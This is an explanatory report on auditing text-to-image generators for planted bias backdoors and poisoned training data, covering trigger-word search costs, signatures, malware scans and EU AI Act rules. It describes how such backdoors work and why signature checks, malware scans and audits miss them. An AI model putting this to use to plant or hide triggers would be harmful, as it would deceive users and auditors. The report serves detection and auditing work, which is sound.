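An auditor who already suspects a particular prompt and attribute needs very few pictures to test a model. When asked for a doctor reading, the clean model produces a dark-skinned doctor about 18 percent of the time, and the poisoned model about 81 percent. Out of 20 pictures, that is about four from the clean model and 16 from the poisoned one. If the auditor flags any model that produces ten or more, and the pictures are independent, the test will miss the poisoned model about once in 2,600 tries and wrongly flag the clean one about once in 800.

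The 20 pictures should come from 20 different prompts, since one odd phrase could produce a lopsided set even in a clean model.

An auditor needs more pictures to detect a smaller bias. For elderly Chinese people eating, the rate was 43.9 percent in the clean model and 68.8 percent in the poisoned one. An auditor would need about 40 pictures to tell these apart with false positive and false negative rates of 5 percent each, and about 80 to lower both to 1 percent.

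*Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* calls 50 images too few to measure gender bias. It cites an earlier study that found only 28 percent men in Stable Diffusion's images, when others had found between 58 and 71 percent. The sample size can't explain that gap of at least 30 percentage points, because the standard error with 50 images is about six points. The prompts are a more likely cause, since the earlier study asked only for "a person" and similar phrases.

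Prompts matter just as much in larger studies. *Quantifying Bias* found 58.3 percent men in images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, while Gupta and Brown found 77.0 percent in images from the same model using prompts about occupations. A model has no single correct male share, so an auditor can't take a baseline from another study unless the prompts are the same.

### Searching for unknown trigger words

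The harder case is an auditor who doesn't know which words to test. Naseh and colleagues consider it infeasible to try every combination. Shan and colleagues counted 22,833 different valid English words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, which gives a rough size for the task:

$$\frac{22{,}833\times22{,}832}{2}\approx261\text{ million pairs},\qquad 261\text{ million}\times20\approx5.2\text{ billion images}.$$

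At one image per second, a single graphics card would need 165 years. A thousand cards would need about two months, which is expensive, but a large company could afford it. Someone testing a closed service at two cents per image would pay more than 100 million dollars.

This is an upper limit for two-word triggers, and a sensible search could be far smaller. Most of these pairs, such as "carburettor" and "whispering", hardly ever occur in a prompt, so an attacker who wants to reach ordinary users has no reason to choose them. The auditor could test only the kinds of pair that Naseh and colleagues used, a noun with a verb or adjective. Pairing 2,000 common nouns with 1,000 common verbs and adjectives gives two million pairs and 40 million images, which would take the thousand cards about 11 hours. An auditor interested only in people might pair 200 nouns with 500 other words, which requires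 two million images. One card could produce those in 23 days.

Longer prompts could shrink the search again. A prompt with ten different content words contains 45 pairs, so one picture would test all 45 at once. Naseh and colleagues found that the planted biases survived in prompts of more than 30 tokens, but nobody seems to have tried using long prompts to search for them.

Testers can also use the fact that one trigger word can partly activate a backdoor by itself. Testing every word alone takes only about 457,000 images and would probably have exposed the female professor backdoor. It would have missed the yellow wall backdoor, because either trigger word alone produced yellow walls only slightly more often than it did in the clean model. With three trigger words, the same vocabulary would give about two trillion combinations, although fewer users would enter all three.

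Several programs search for biased prompts automatically. *MineTheGap* (2025) compares a model's pictures with many written variations of the prompt to find possibilities that the pictures leave out. It flagged captions that had passed an older tool, OpenBias, which proposes possible biases and then has a vision-language model answer questions about the pictures. For a lioness walking in tall grass, OpenBias proposed checking the height of the grass and the colour of the animal, which were hard for the vision-language model to judge. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) also looks for new biased prompts without a list compiled by people, and suggests using the search to audit models after attempts to remove their biases.

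These searches should work best when bias increases gradually from one prompt to the next, because each result can then guide the choice of the next prompt. When a trigger combines two words and each has little effect alone, the results offer little guidance until a prompt happens to include both.

*AutoDebias* needs only a few images per prompt to find attributes that turn up unusually often, such as a bandana on a doctor. Small samples also produce false positives, so it ignores attributes below a set threshold. If each of the 261 million pairs had the same one-in-800 chance of a false positive as the doctor test, a search of them all would produce about 320,000. Testing each flagged pair again with 20 new pictures would leave about 400, so an auditor can remove most chance results with fairly little extra work. Repeating the test does not filter out the real biases that a clean model learned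 from ordinary data.

### Planted or inherited

An unpoisoned SDXL model generated men in more than 90 percent of its pictures of cinematic professors. An auditor who found the same result in an unfamiliar model could not tell from the pictures whether an attacker had inserted the bias or the model had learned it from ordinary web data.

Bayes' rule makes the difficulty precise. Let $S$ stand for the event that a search finds at least one strong slant. Then

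$$\frac{P(\text{poisoned}\mid S)}{P(\text{clean}\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid\text{poisoned})}{P(S\mid\text{clean})}\times\frac{P(\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{clean})}.$$

A search of two million word pairs would almost certainly find a strong slant even in a clean model. Finding one is therefore about as likely whether or not the model was poisoned, so it barely changes the odds of poisoning.

A slant is more suspicious if it adds a brand that the prompt didn't request. Clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced one mention of "Starbucks" for coffee prompts, compared with 633 after poisoning. A slant is also more suspicious if it is strong for two words together but weak for each alone. However, clean models react to word combinations too, and nobody has measured how often they do so this strongly.

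A clean reference model provides much better evidence. Many downloaded models are fine-tuned copies of a public one, so an auditor can give both the same prompts. If only the copy draws dark-skinned doctors reading, the change happened during fine-tuning. But it may have been an accident, caused by an unbalanced set of training pictures. An original release usually has no clean copy to compare it with.

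An investigator needs evidence from outside the model to show that someone planted the slant, such as the training set containing the suspicious pictures, a record of who added them, or messages about the plan. With the full data, the developer could also retrain the model without those pictures and check whether the slant disappears, but that would be expensive for a large model. A regulator might be able to demand such records, while a user has to rely on what the developer publishes.

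Proof that someone planted a bias matters less to people who only have to decide whether to use a model. A company that wants varied pictures of doctors can reject a heavily biased model without knowing where the bias came from. Such proof matters for assigning blame and for deciding whether to trust the publisher's other files.

### What a signature shows

Someone who downloads a model can at least check that its files are the ones the developer released. The developer computes a hash of the files and signs it with a private key. The user recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed even one weight, the check fails.

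The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool for signing models in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) say in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that it handles models of any format or size. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the method is now part of two model-sharing sites, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle.

According to Google (2025), users can verify that a model is "exactly the model that was created by the developers". This check protects against an attacker who swaps the file on a server or edits it with a method like EvilEdit and passes it off as the original. It also exposes an imitation account if the user checks who signed the model.

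The OpenSSF case study lists data poisoning among the threats that led to the project, but a signature can't detect it. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned pictures will sign the poisoned model, and the signature will be valid. The same is true if the developer is the attacker. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* states that signed uploads guarantee a file's origin but not its safety.

### Why malware scans miss backdoors

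Model-sharing sites scan uploaded files, mainly for harmful code. Many older models use a Python format called pickle, which can contain instructions as well as data. A computer may run those instructions as soon as someone loads the file, so code hidden in the file can steal passwords before the model generates any images.

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the site runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, whenever someone uploads a change. A second scan lists the outside functions that a pickle file calls and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that this is "not 100% foolproof". The site also shows results from scanners made by two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI. JFrog's scanner examines any code it finds inside model weights, because such code is not always malicious. Protect AI's looks for attacks that use pickle and other formats.

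Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, has extended it to recognise dangerous instructions in common model formats within milliseconds. Civitai's *ModelClamScan* describes a ClamAV scan for model files. Civitai's *model versions* shows the record for one image generator of about 6.8 gigabytes, which lists its hashes and a "Success" for both the pickle scan and the virus scan.

None of these scans runs the model to check the images it generates. A learned backdoor consists of ordinary model weights, so there is no malicious code to find. The safetensors format, which stores weights without executable code, removes the danger from pickle but not the backdoor. A MasqLoRA adapter in that format could pass every malware scan because it contains no malware. This would explain why the sites' upload checks didn't flag the poisoned adapters that Chen and colleagues uploaded.

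Sites that host models could also run crude tests of their behaviour. According to Cisco's announcement, Hugging Face had nearly 1.9 million models and gained a new one every seven seconds. Vice and colleagues counted about 56,240 text-to-image models there, or 3 percent. If new uploads have the same mix, an image generator arrives about every four minutes. Generating the 300 pictures in Vice and colleagues' test takes five minutes at one per second, so two graphics cards could keep up. Such a test would catch a model that puts logos everywhere, but its prompts would rarely include the two words that trigger a hidden bias.

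### Open weights and closed services

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes outside-the-box access from black-box and white-box access. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. Outsiders usually get white-box access to a published model but little outside-the-box access.

| What an outsider can do | Published weights | Closed service |
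|---|---|---|
| Count attributes in generated pictures | Yes | Yes, at the provider's price and within its limits |
| Repeat a test later on the same model | Yes | Only if the provider keeps that version available |
| Run detectors that read attention or noise predictions | Yes | No, unless the provider shares those signals |
| Compare the model with the one it came from | Often, if that model is public | Rarely |
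| Inspect the training pictures | Only if the developer publishes them | Only if the provider grants access |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs, because the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. The guarantee is weaker for an online image service, because the images show only what the service produced for the auditor's account on the day of the test. A provider can rewrite prompts before they reach the model, replace the model overnight, or treat some users differently, as Huang suggests for the mood-changing module.

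*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that white-box access typically doesn't include the training data, which would be the best evidence of planting. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a backdoor whose trigger depends on a digital signature. Without the secret key, nobody could feasibly find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. The paper also proves that, for some simple kinds of network, an inspector with all the weights couldn't tell the two models apart, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

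The proofs cover models that learn from labelled examples, such as classifiers, but not diffusion models. They also have limited relevance to social bias. Only the attacker can set off a trigger hidden behind a secret key, whereas a slant meant to reach the public must respond to words that the public types, and an auditor can test those words.

### Confirmed cases

As of October 2026, no one appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker poisoned the training data of an image generator in general use or gave one a hidden learned backdoor. Researchers built the known examples for experiments. Artists have been able to download Nightshade since January 2024, so web collections almost certainly contain some images altered with it, but no developer seems to have confirmed that these images damaged a released model.

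The lack of reported cases is fairly good evidence against conspicuous backdoors in popular models, since users would have complained. It is weak evidence against subtle inserted bias, because few people are looking for it.

Model files can also contain malicious code, which is a separate problem from poisoned training data. In *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (2024), JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful code. One opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the victim's computer. Security companies also call this a backdoor, so news of "backdoored models" often concerns an attack on the computer that loads the file rather than anything the model has learned.

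At least one developer has openly acknowledged a milder slant. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that it had changed DALL-E 2 to draw more diverse people when a prompt didn't specify race or gender. It made the change to the system around the model and said it aimed to reduce bias. Outsiders could have measured the difference by counting the people shown in the images, but they know it was deliberate because OpenAI said so.

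### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act deals with poisoning and with training data in separate articles, which apply to different products.

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent and detect data poisoning, meaning manipulated training data, or manipulated pre-trained components. High-risk systems include those that employers use to select job applicants, but not ordinary image generators. The duty isn't in force yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

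The reference to unauthorised third parties leaves a gap even then. A company that slants its own model is not an unauthorised third party.

Article 53 is more relevant to image generators because it covers providers of general-purpose AI models. It has applied since 2 August 2025, although the European Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

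The Commission's guidelines say that a text-to-image model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. The first version of Stable Diffusion may fall below that line. At $10^{14}$ operations per second for each GPU, its training comes to

$$150{,}000\times3{,}600\times10^{14}=5.4\times10^{22}.$$

Larger models are more likely to qualify. Someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Almost no one who publishes a LoRA adapter, poisoned or not, exceeds that threshold.

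The public summary would improve on current practice, given that three of the 13 models in Wu and colleagues' survey had no concrete information about their training data. But it is too coarse to reveal poisoned data. Under the Commission's template, providers name large public datasets and, for data they collected from the web, list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content taken. An abandoned website with a few hundred altered pictures would not make the list. Naming LAION-400M also doesn't show which pictures a developer downloaded from its links, since the pictures at those links may have changed.

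The technical documentation goes further and has to describe where the data came from, how the provider filtered it, and any methods for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. The provider gives it to regulators on request but doesn't have to publish it. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Regulators can therefore demand more paperwork for closed models, whose weights outsiders can't examine, than for open ones, whose weights are available but whose data history may not be.

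In the United States, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST AI 100-2) describes poisoning attacks and possible defences, but it is voluntary guidance. Neither the taxonomy nor Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires an image generator to pass a test for hidden triggers, or its provider to keep copies or hashes of the training pictures. Without those, an investigator who suspected poisoning years later might have no record of the original pictures to compare against.
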